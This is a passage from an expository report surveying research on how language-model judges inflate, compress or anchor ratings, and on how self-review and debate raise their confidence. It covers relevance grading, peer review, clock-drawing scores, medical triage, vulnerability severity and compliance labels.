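Models can give inflated ratings even when they have all the information they need. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues asked four models to rate how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. A judge can tell that a passage contains no answer by reading it, but the models rated 45% to 67% of passages above the human label and only 5% to 12% below it. Most of the errors were mild, with irrelevant passages receiving a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3.

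Missing information can't explain this, so the argument from absence is at best incomplete. The four models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may read more accurately. The scale also can't go below 0, so any error on a passage that humans labeled 0 is an overestimate.

Labels also tended to fall when Yu and colleagues had another model summarise passages without changing their meaning. Expanding the passages raised the labels of those that had started low but sometimes lowered the labels of the highest-rated ones. Chance could account for some of the changes after expansion, because the researchers had selected passages by the label each model first gave them. The lower labels for summaries are harder to explain by chance.

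The models' confidence did not indicate which labels were wrong. On one of the two test collections, Gemma assigned its label an average probability of 98.7% when it correctly judged a passage relevant and 98.9% when it did so incorrectly. Giving more weight to the more confident ratings at a later stage would not have improved the results.

Results are more mixed for peer review of scientific papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers submitted to two AI conferences. Most of the models gave higher ratings than the humans did. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.50 to 2.43 points higher on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference and year. That model was also the most lenient judge in the essay audit described earlier. But GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than the humans did in two of the three sets,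 and GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower in all three.

Stated confidence was more uniform. Most models reported confidence 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the human reviewers did, and Li and colleagues note that even models with cautious ratings could be more confident than people. A first pass can therefore get severity roughly right and still give an inflated confidence rating to later passes.

Leniency can't explain both these ratings and the CVSS scores, because a high mark favours a paper but a high severity score counts against a program. Both results could occur if models tend to accept the claims in the text they rate, since authors stress the merits of their work and bug reporters stress the danger. Feng and colleagues point out that reporters' rewards typically rise with severity. No study has tested this explanation across the two tasks, and GPT-5.4's low marks show that it doesn't hold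 for every model.

### Scores pulled toward the middle

Other studies found that models give scores too close to the middle of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score drawings of a clock face, a common screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for something nobody could recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate clock. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0. Of the 100 that should have scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

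An error at either end of a scale can only go inward, so some errors toward the centre are unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on scored drawings. Errors toward the centre affected 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, a moderate excess. They interpret the excess as reluctance to use extreme scores. However, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, slightly more often than it gave a 5 to those that deserved one, which suggests that it may simply have had trouble telling the two apart. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%.

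A low score on this test means a serious problem, so the pull toward the middle of the scale understated the worst cases and overstated the mildest. The overstatement became large once the researchers counted every score of 3 or below as impaired. By that rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 72% of the drawings that should have passed, compared with 19% for GPT-5. Scores that are slightly too close to the middle can produce many false alarms if the cut-off is just beyond it.

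### Medical triage, where models also rate urgency too low

Models do not always assume the worst. Medical triage is close to risk rating, since the question is how soon a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was too slow for 52% of the emergencies in the test. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. The product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or on the verge of respiratory failure, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

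Emergency is the highest level, so any error on an emergency case is an underrating. The product also did badly on cases that needed no urgent care, so its errors resemble those on the clock drawings more than a general tendency to underrate urgency. In borderline cases, its recommendations also shifted when family or friends made light of the symptoms, mostly toward less urgent care. This fits the habit of accepting the account in the text, though here it mostly led to lower ratings.

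Two further benchmarks measured errors in both directions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems and includes comparatively recent models. *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

| Subject and model | Urgency too low | Urgency too high |
|---|---|---|
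| Breathing problems: ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems: Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression: ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression: Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression: Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In five of the six rows, the model underrated urgency more often than it overrated it. The models differ mainly in how often they underrate urgency, while their rates of overrating it are similar. Older evidence suggests that overrating is more common. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found underrating rates of 2% to 17.2% and overrating rates of 8% to 29%, although the studies it covers defined these errors differently.

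In a small comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies but overrated a kidney infection, an error much like the first of the three in the CVSS study. Gemini mentioned that the infection could progress to kidney damage or sepsis, neither of which the patient had. Considering possible complications is often sensible in medicine, because waiting to see whether they occur can be fatal.

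Irrelevant detail can also raise a first rating. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimate the risk that a psychiatric patient would need hospital care. Adding medically irrelevant details raised the average predicted risk in every model and with every prompt, and it made the scores more variable. The comparison doesn't show whether the lower or higher scores were more accurate, but it suggests that ratings could rise in a chain if one stage pads a case with background and the next stage rates the padded version.

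### What vendors and maintainers report

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cut over-reported severity in Codex Security by more than 90%. It didn't give the starting rate, so it's hard to tell how many findings are still overrated. If half were overrated before the cut, up to 5% still are, and if a tenth were, up to 1% still are. In the 30 days before the announcement, the product reported 11,353 critical or high-severity findings in outside customers' code. If the same rates apply at those severity levels, at most about 570 of these findings would be overrated under the first assumption, or 110 under the second. OpenAI didn't say what it counted as over-reported or who decided.

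In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the reports the project now receives as technically correct but "often wrong about security". He says AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug endangers anyone. He dates the end of curl's bug bounty to February 2026, so payments from the project can't explain why later reports overstate the risk, although credit for a published vulnerability might.

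*curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 suspected vulnerabilities that an Anthropic service for scanning open-source projects sent to curl in November 2026. The service rated one Medium and the other 44 Low. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all Low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities. About 80% of its reports were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for reports to curl earlier in the year.

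Unlike the models in the CVSS study, this scanner used Low freely, but its ratings were still too high because most of the findings didn't qualify even as Low. The two results aren't directly comparable because, according to Stenberg, the curl project doesn't believe in CVSS scoring and assigns one of four levels by judgment instead. The maintainers had also recently raised the bar for Low, so they might have accepted some of the 36 bugs a year earlier.

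The batch also can't show whether the scanner's ratings are too high on average, because a list of suspected vulnerabilities leaves out any that the scanner took for harmless. The same delivery included 23 findings that the scanner had labelled ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet assessed when Stenberg wrote. If some prove to be vulnerabilities, the scanner also underrates some flaws. It had also found one of the worst curl flaws in years, which let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The maintainers rated it High rather than Critical only because an attack would need an unlikely set of conditions. A team that automatically lowered all the scanner's ratings would have given that repair lower priority.

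## How an earlier rating steers the next reviewer

A first rating that is too high can do more harm when later reviewers see it before forming their own view. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to move toward a number or label they have already seen. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Kapetanovic and colleagues report that people's estimates were about 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

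The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, participants guessed how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Those who first compared the number with 65 guessed 48 on average, and those who first compared it with 12 guessed 26.

Anchoring pulls a rating toward the earlier one but not past it. Suppose a reviewer who would rate the debug file 50 out of 100 on a blind reading sees an earlier rating of 70 and settles on 60. The new rating is inflated, but it is still lower than the first. Anchoring explains why an inflated rating stays too high better than it explains why ratings climb from pass to pass. A climb needs another cause, such as a harsher reviewer or a summary that omits the caveats. Ratings could also climb if high earlier ratings influence reviewers more than low ones do.

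### When a reviewer should use an earlier rating

A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, but an earlier rating often carries some information about the case. The first rater may have opened a file that the reviewer can't open. Even if both had the same evidence, each reading has its own errors, and combining two readings can cancel some of them. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate combination gives the earlier rating a weight of

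weight = v₂ / ( v₁ + v₂ )

where v₁ is the variance of the earlier rating's error and v₂ that of the reviewer's own. If both typically err by 15 points, the weight is one half, and the move from 50 to 60 in the example was correct. If the first rater only skimmed the case and typically errs by 30 points, the weight drops to 0.2 and the reviewer should stop at 54. A random number deserves no weight at all.

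Review chains often fail to meet these conditions. Two models that read the same misleading summary share its errors, and first ratings are often too high. A reviewer who sees only "High" cannot tell how much weight that rating deserves.

A manager who asks for a second review usually wants to know whether somebody else would reach the same conclusion from the evidence, as well as wanting an accurate rating. A reviewer who has blended in the first rating may give a more accurate one, but the manager can no longer learn much from the agreement between the two. Blind re-rating avoids this problem because the second reviewer doesn't see the first rating.

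### Twenty texts with a random prior score

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how far LLM judges depart from independence. They used 20 short texts that GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

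Each judge scored the same text under three conditions. In the first, it received only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also received a notice that the text was a revision. In the third, it received the revision notice, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Because the text didn't change, an independent judge should have given the same average score in each condition. The researchers made 100 calls for every combination of model, text, condition and four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations, and got 185,271 usable scores.

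The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 points |
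| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained a prior score. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect, and its rise in passes could be due to chance. The effect didn't vary consistently with model size, since scores shifted considerably for the Llama with 3 billion parameters but hardly at all for those with 8 and 70 billion. Claude's interval is wide because its shift varied greatly between texts. These averages come from only 20 texts and may not hold for others.

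The effect was weakest in code review, the task most similar to rating a software flaw. The average shift was −0.047, compared with −0.282 for creative writing, −0.322 for summarisation and −0.338 for factual questions. Code may give a judge more definite facts to rely on, but the study didn't test this. The study used only five code texts and results differed widely between models, so this is weak evidence that anchoring would be smaller in security work.

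The judges didn't know that the prior scores were random. The prompt presented each score as a genuine evaluation, apparently of an earlier attempt, and a failed attempt is a slight reason to expect faults in the next one. The experiment therefore shows that the judges weren't independent, but not that they would follow a number they knew to be meaningless.

### The presence of a score and its value

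Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether judges simply average their own view with the earlier score, in which case a prior score of 1 would lower the new score more than one of 3.9. They examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score for a creative-writing text on which the effect was strong. Without metadata, the digit 5 had a probability of 92.6% and the digit 4 had 7.4%. With a prior score in the prompt, the probability of 4 rose to almost 100%, with almost no difference between prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9.

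This suggests that the presence of a score mattered more than its value. The average score on this text was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone, and 4.36 with the full block, so the notice accounts for nearly a third of the drop. The attempt number or the layout might explain some of the rest. Separating these effects would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number, which the study didn't include.

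The pattern isn't general. Among three Llama models, only the smallest showed anything like it, and the other two barely reacted to the metadata. GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summarisation text that the researchers used to test remedies, where the value of the prior score mattered a lot. Each extra point of prior score went with an extra 0.27 points in the new score, so the text got about 0.8 points more with a prior score of 3.9 than with a prior score of 1.

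### Whether a high first rating pulls later ones up

All the prior scores in the experiment were below the pass mark, because the researchers were imitating a process in which accepted work doesn't come back for review. Later ratings moved down. The experiment did not test whether a high first rating would pull later ones up, so that remains an inference.

GPT-4.1 also responded differently to prior scores on the two texts. If the linear trend on the summarisation text continued upward, a prior score of 5 would produce a new score of about 4.5, above the 4.25 that the text received without metadata. On the creative-writing text, any prior score seemed to lower the rating by the same amount, perhaps because the mention of an earlier failure made the judge harsher. If so, it is unclear what a high prior score would do.

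Experiments outside scoring have used high anchors. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's estimates averaged 21 after it was shown a number between 10 and 20, and 106 after a number between 100 and 200. People who answered the same question averaged 22.5 and 80.5. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring when GPT-3, an older model, estimated the length of a sequence after being shown a small or large number.

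More recent models give mixed results. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked six model configurations 50 factual questions. Each question followed a number that was either 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low and was described as the output of a random-number generator. An index of 0 means that the two numbers led to the same estimate, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored about 0.95, so its estimate after the high number would typically be more than twice its estimate after the low one. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a gap of about 3%, and it was also small for two much newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

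The small anchoring effect in GPT-6.1 Sol may not carry over to risk ratings. A preliminary check suggested that it already knew many of the answers, and a model that knows the answer doesn't need the anchor, but a severity rating has no established answer for it to recall. Jhang also asked the models which of two options was better for a person in everyday situations. A label that the prompt described as random shifted several models' choices only slightly, whereas an informed adviser's recommendation shifted all of the models' choices substantially. An earlier "High" in a review chain resembles the adviser's recommendation, so a model that ignores random numbers may still follow it.

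*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to severity rating. An AI decision model called Jev judged the same shoplifting case each time, with a prompt that began with the sum of two dice. Changing the sum changed the average sentence Jev gave. In a 2006 experiment, dice also influenced the sentences given by experienced legal professionals, so a human approver at the end of a chain isn't automatically a safeguard.

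But other people's opinions don't affect every judge the same way. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate the same answer with and without the views of six invented people. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B rated the answer higher when all six views were correct and lower when all six were wrong. Four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. Some judges may have rated the answer by contrast with the views around it. The views were answers, not scores, so they are only loosely comparable to a prior rating, but the results are a reason not to assume that every model moves toward what it has just read.

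A high first rating is therefore likely to raise later ratings in some models, but its effect in others is uncertain. None of these experiments used an earlier risk rating as the anchor.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels from a working system. A company used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to check marketing messages against its rules and label them as compliant, drifting or prohibited. People also labelled 441 of the messages, and judged by their labels, the model got 222 wrong and 219 right.

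GPT-4.1 then relabelled the 222 wrongly labelled cases. It corrected 48 (21.62%) when it didn't see the old label, but only 25 (11.26%) when the prompt included the old label, the revision notice and the attempt number. The revision notice alone made no real difference (22.97% corrected). Anchoring doesn't explain most of the remaining errors, since GPT-4.1 repeated the old mistake in 146 cases without seeing the old label, compared with 181 when it saw the label.

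The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the first model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26% without metadata to 68.49%. Of the 167 it had judged correctly without metadata, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%).

These data come closer than the numerical scores to testing for an upward pull. Some of the 119 drifting messages must have received the label "prohibited", presumably the more serious one. But the published figures combine all the flips, so they don't show whether overly severe labels influenced the next reviewer as much as overly mild ones.

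Every supplied label was wrong, so the test could only show harm. In the real system, about half of the old labels were right. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was correct on 215 of the 441 messages. Showing it the real labels would lead to 23 fewer corrections among the messages whose old labels were wrong, but it could also prevent some of the 52 errors GPT-4.1 made by itself on messages whose old labels were right. Nobody measured this, so overall accuracy might rise or fall. The loss of independence is clearer, because GPT-4.1 caught fewer of the first model's mistakes when it was shown that model's labels.

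### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the earlier rating. Another is to make it reason through the criteria before it scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both on GPT-4.1, first with the single summarisation text:

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with prior score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
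| Warning to disregard metadata | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift, and reasoning increased it by almost half. The shift grew because reasoning raised the score the text got without metadata, not because it lowered the anchored score. That benefit vanished when a prior score was present. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer mattered, but the presence of any prior score still lowered the rating. A team that checked only whether higher prior scores led to higher new ones would have concluded that the warning worked.

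The warning did better on the compliance labels. In the test with deliberately wrong labels, accuracy with the warning was 74.43% whether or not the metadata was shown, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments (4.29%) flipped to the supplied label. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 flipped (13.42%), which isn't clearly different from the ordinary prompt. The warning was less effective on the first model's real mistakes. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.73% of them without metadata and 22.52% with it, so the earlier label still had some influence.

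*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found that longer reasoning didn't help. Across seven models, no amount of extra reasoning reduced anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it slightly on all five test questions, but with so few questions the result fell just short of statistical significance. Stronger models may be less susceptible to anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. According to Jhang's summary of the literature, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found weaker anchoring in larger models and in those built for reasoning, while other work found that it persisted in stronger GPT models.

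The evidence on prompts comes mostly from one model, and a wording that works for labels can fail for scores. Leaving the earlier rating out of the prompt doesn't depend on wording, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it wherever the workflow allows.

### A second pass that changed nothing

A reviewer can also stick too firmly to its first judgment. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug research. If the model reported less than high confidence, or used words such as "might" or "unclear", the software prompted it to reconsider and showed it a separate classifier's output. This happened for 22.2% of the papers, and the model didn't change any of its decisions.

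Rahgozar and Mortezaagha attribute this to anchoring, suggesting that the model holds to a decision once it has committed to it with reasons. Their published prompt makes that doubtful because it includes the model's earlier confidence but not its decision. Unless the software also kept the earlier conversation, which they don't describe, the model couldn't see what it had decided. It was rereading the same abstract at a temperature of zero, so one would expect the same answer. The model had also never deferred much to the classifier, disagreeing with it on more than half of the papers even when the classifier's opinion was in the prompt from the start.

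A stable judgment doesn't fully explain the results either. They changed when every paper's first prompt included the classifier's opinion. In the review of ADHD treatments, for example, the model found 89% of the relevant papers instead of 84%. The opinion seems to have influenced some decisions when it was in the first prompt but none when it came in the second, as we would expect if the model anchored on its first decision.

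The first pass used the same prompt as the ordinary single-pass condition, so if no decision changed afterward, the two conditions should have had nearly the same results. In the review of anti-inflammatory drugs, however, 14.3% of the papers selected in the two-pass condition were relevant, compared with 12.0% in the single-pass condition. A second call for 22.2% of papers should also have raised the average from 324 tokens (fragments of text) per paper to more than 400, but the reported average is 323. The paper doesn't resolve these discrepancies, and until someone does, the finding that no decisions changed is weak evidence for either explanation.

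Whatever the cause, a second pass that never changes anything adds no assurance. Let p be the chance that a rating is right before the review, a the share of right ratings that the reviewer confirms, and b the share of wrong ratings that it confirms. Then

P ( right | confirmed ) = p·a / ( p·a + (1 − p)·b )

A reviewer's confirmation is informative only to the extent that the reviewer would have objected to a wrong rating. If the reviewer confirms everything, a rating that was 80% likely to be right is still 80% likely to be right after confirmation. If the reviewer confirms 95% of right ratings and 40% of wrong ones, that likelihood rises to about 90%.

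Without seeing the old labels on the compliance messages, GPT-4.1 agreed with 76% of the right ones and 66% of the wrong ones. Its agreement would therefore raise the chance that a label is right only from about 50% to about 53%. The next person in the chain may see only that two models agreed, and is unlikely to guess how little that raised the chance. To work out how much a confirmation should count, a team needs an estimate of b, which it can get directly from the known false findings in a repeat-review test.

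### Which review comes first

Anchoring can also occur within a single pass, when a model reads several reviews and combines them. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, studied meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews of a scientific paper and recommend acceptance or rejection. For 50 papers with published reviews, they estimated how strongly each reviewer's score influenced the final decision. The first review had a weight of 0.255 when GPT-4o decided and 0.193 when human committees did.

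The comparison suggests that the first review has a stronger pull on the model, but the study is small. The paper gives no margin of error for the two weights, and with 50 papers and up to five reviewers whose scores tend to agree, a difference of 0.06 could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model attends too much to early text, but their regression can't show that. They also used the reviews in only one order, so some of the weight may come from what the first reviewers wrote rather than their position.

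Shuffling the reviews would show whether their order affects the combined rating. If a model combines a High, a Medium and a Low into High when the High comes first but into Medium when it comes last, the order caused the difference, because the evidence is the same. In many security queues, the finder's rating comes first, and the finder is often the stage most prone to overrating.

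## How self-review and debate raise confidence

A reviewer can also become more confident in a rating just by arguing for it, without seeing anyone else's rating. Suppose a model is 50% confident that the debug file holds a token, and a form then asks it to justify the finding. The model's justification enters its context window, so its next confidence rating is based partly on its own argument, even though nobody has opened the file.

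Asking a model to justify a finding also affects which reasons it writes down. Suppose the odds that the finding is correct start at 1 to 1, and six considerations bear on it. Three double the odds and three halve them, so together they leave the probability at 50%. A model asked to justify the finding lists the three in favour, and a reader who relies on that list alone arrives at odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Even if all three reasons are true, the reader is wrong to treat them as a fair sample of the considerations.

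A model may struggle to notice this in its own writing. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model reviews its own answer with the same parameters that produced it, so the review shares the answer's blind spots, and more reflection may strengthen the model's confidence in a mistake. The paper offers this explanation without measuring it, but several experiments have tested parts of it.

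### A model that sees its own first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest part, which is what happens when a model sees its earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second prompt asked for a final choice and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include made-up advice attributed to another model. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, scaled to match its accuracy.

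When the advice was blank, the model's final confidence was almost exactly right on average if its first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high if that answer was visible. In the visible case, the model never changed its answer. This is close to a pure case of confirmation drift, because the only added information was the model's own earlier answer.

In a simpler task, picking the even one of two numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it must have reread the question rather than just copying the answer it was shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see their first one. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

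Disagreement had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / ( 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 ) ≈ 63%

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice by an average factor of 2.58, which would lower its confidence to about 37% in this example. It gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight. It overreacted even to advice that the prompt described as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance between two options. If its initial confidence was below about 77%, it switched more often than not.

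Self-review tends to raise confidence in a finding when every stage in the chain endorses it, but a single objection could lower confidence by more than is justified.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Debate adds an opponent, which should restrain confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They ran 240 debates, 60 in each of four set-ups, giving 120 debater appearances per set-up.

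Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. Both sides wrote their openings and placed their first bets before seeing any of the other's speeches. By the last bet, each had read two of its opponent's speeches.

| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Rise | Debates with both sides above 75% |
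|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.92% | 77.67% | 83.26% | 10.34 points | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.08% | 69.07% | 75.20% | 11.12 points | 35.0% |
| Copies told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.00% | 55.77% | 57.08% | 7.08 points | 0% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.50% | 69.43% | 74.15% | 10.65 points | 33.3% |

Exactly one side wins a debate, so

P ( A wins ) + P ( B wins ) = 100%

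Two opponents' chances of winning a debate add up to 100%. If A's chance is 83%, B's is 17%, so they can't both be right to claim more than 50%. In the final round of debates between different models, the two models' bets on their own chances of winning added up to about 167% on average.

Prasad and Nguyen say it is logically impossible for both sides to claim more than a 75% chance of winning. That is slightly too strong, because each debater bets just after writing a speech that the other hasn't read. Since their information differs, two sensible debaters could occasionally both be that confident, but not nearly as often as these models were. Both sides bet above 75% in 37 of the 60 debates between different models, so at least 37 bets above 75% lost. Even if the other 23 debates had each added a winning bet above 75%, 37 of 97 such bets would have lost. That is 38%, whereas well-judged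 bets above 75% should lose less than a quarter of the time.

The copies that were told they had an even chance started at 50% on average and still ended above it. Opening bets varied by model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36% and GPT-4o-mini at 57%. The bets also moved closer together during the debates, so part of the rise may come from debaters that started low and rose to 50%. The 1.32-point increase from the rebuttal to the final speech could be due to chance.

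Human debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study that the paper cites, American college debaters put their chance of winning at about 65% on average. Their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

### Whether arguments count as new information

A debater that reads new arguments may have good reason to change its bet, but new arguments can't justify a rise in the average bet. An argument that improves one side's chances reduces the other's by the same amount, and exactly half of all debaters win, so well-judged bets have to average 50% in every round. In the debates between different models, the average was 23 points too high before any debater had read an opposing speech and 33 points too high at the end.

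This result may not apply directly to risk ratings, because the debaters were betting on whether they would win, not on whether the motion was true, and they had to defend a side they hadn't chosen. A reviewer that is free to change its verdict may behave differently. A finder that has to defend its rating against a reviewer is closer to the debaters' situation.

The study also couldn't check individual bets against results, because it had no reliable record of who had won. Its AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

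Tests with altered prompts suggest that one-sided reasons cause part of the rise. When the researchers asked debaters to think about why they would win and why their opponent might, confidence rose by only 3.05 points, from 67.03% to 70.08%. Telling debaters that their opponent was highly skilled, when it was really a copy of themselves, limited the rise to 6.7 points.

### Discussions that correct mistakes

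Discussion can also make answers more accurate. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) paired two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first and stated its confidence. The other looked for flaws in that answer but was free to agree. If it disagreed, the first model could defend or change its answer, and the second then gave the final response.

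Discussion raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.16% to 89.41% and DeepSeek's from 78.03% to 87.45%. The gains were largest on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, and where the models were weakest. DeepSeek's accuracy on these rose from 67.94% to 80.04%.

In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the discussion corrected it. A team that asked for a second opinion only when the first model was unsure would have missed all of these errors, which is a strong reason to review confident findings too.

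Confidence rose as well. A model that agreed with its partner was usually very confident, even if the partner hadn't been. Models that changed their answers were often more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one, and models that defended their answers against criticism didn't become less confident. The researchers had told the first speaker to be confident, which probably raised the starting levels but doesn't obviously explain the later increase.

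Fluent arguments may also have had some influence. Qwen3 wrote longer, more direct replies than the other model and was more persuasive. Vamosi and Forkert note that its answers looked more correct to a non-expert even when they were wrong. Both models were also more likely to concede to a more confident opponent, although the confident critiques may simply have been better.

These questions have definite answers, and the partner can check each step of the reasoning. A risk review is similar when two models disagree about whether a server publishes a folder, but less so when they disagree about how alarming a leak would be. The experiment also has no condition in which a model reconsiders alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required a partner.

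Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with self-review in *The Cost of Consensus*. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics and exam questions over three rounds, then voted. In one condition, each copy read the others' reasoning. In another, it saw only its own previous answer. Self-review was more accurate than debate in all six combinations of model and question set, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The largest gap was for Ministral 3 8B on mathematics, where accuracy was 48.3% with self-review and 20.7% with debate.

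On the mathematics questions, debate raised the share of Qwen2.5 copies that settled on the same answer from 73.0% when they worked alone to 83.5%, but the teams' accuracy was 58.8% with debate and 61.0% without. Anyone who took agreement as a measure of confidence would have trusted the less accurate teams more. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that overconfidence was extreme in every set-up and that debate made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

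Whether a discussion helps depends on how many mistakes it repairs and how many correct answers it spoils:

change in accuracy = ( 1 − a ) × r − a × v

where a is the share of answers that were right beforehand, r the share of wrong answers that the discussion corrects, and v the share of right answers that it overturns. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5 copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and lost 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat this as constructive because the first rate is higher. But if 60% of the answers were right beforehand, the discussion would repair 7.6 answers in every hundred and spoil 7.7. If 80% were right, it would have to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it overturned right ones.

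According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), recent studies find that gains from debate are unstable and often come more from combining answers than from exchanging information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that these gains depend on the number of rounds, the speaking order, and whether the models see each other's reasoning or only the conclusions.

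### When added confidence is earned

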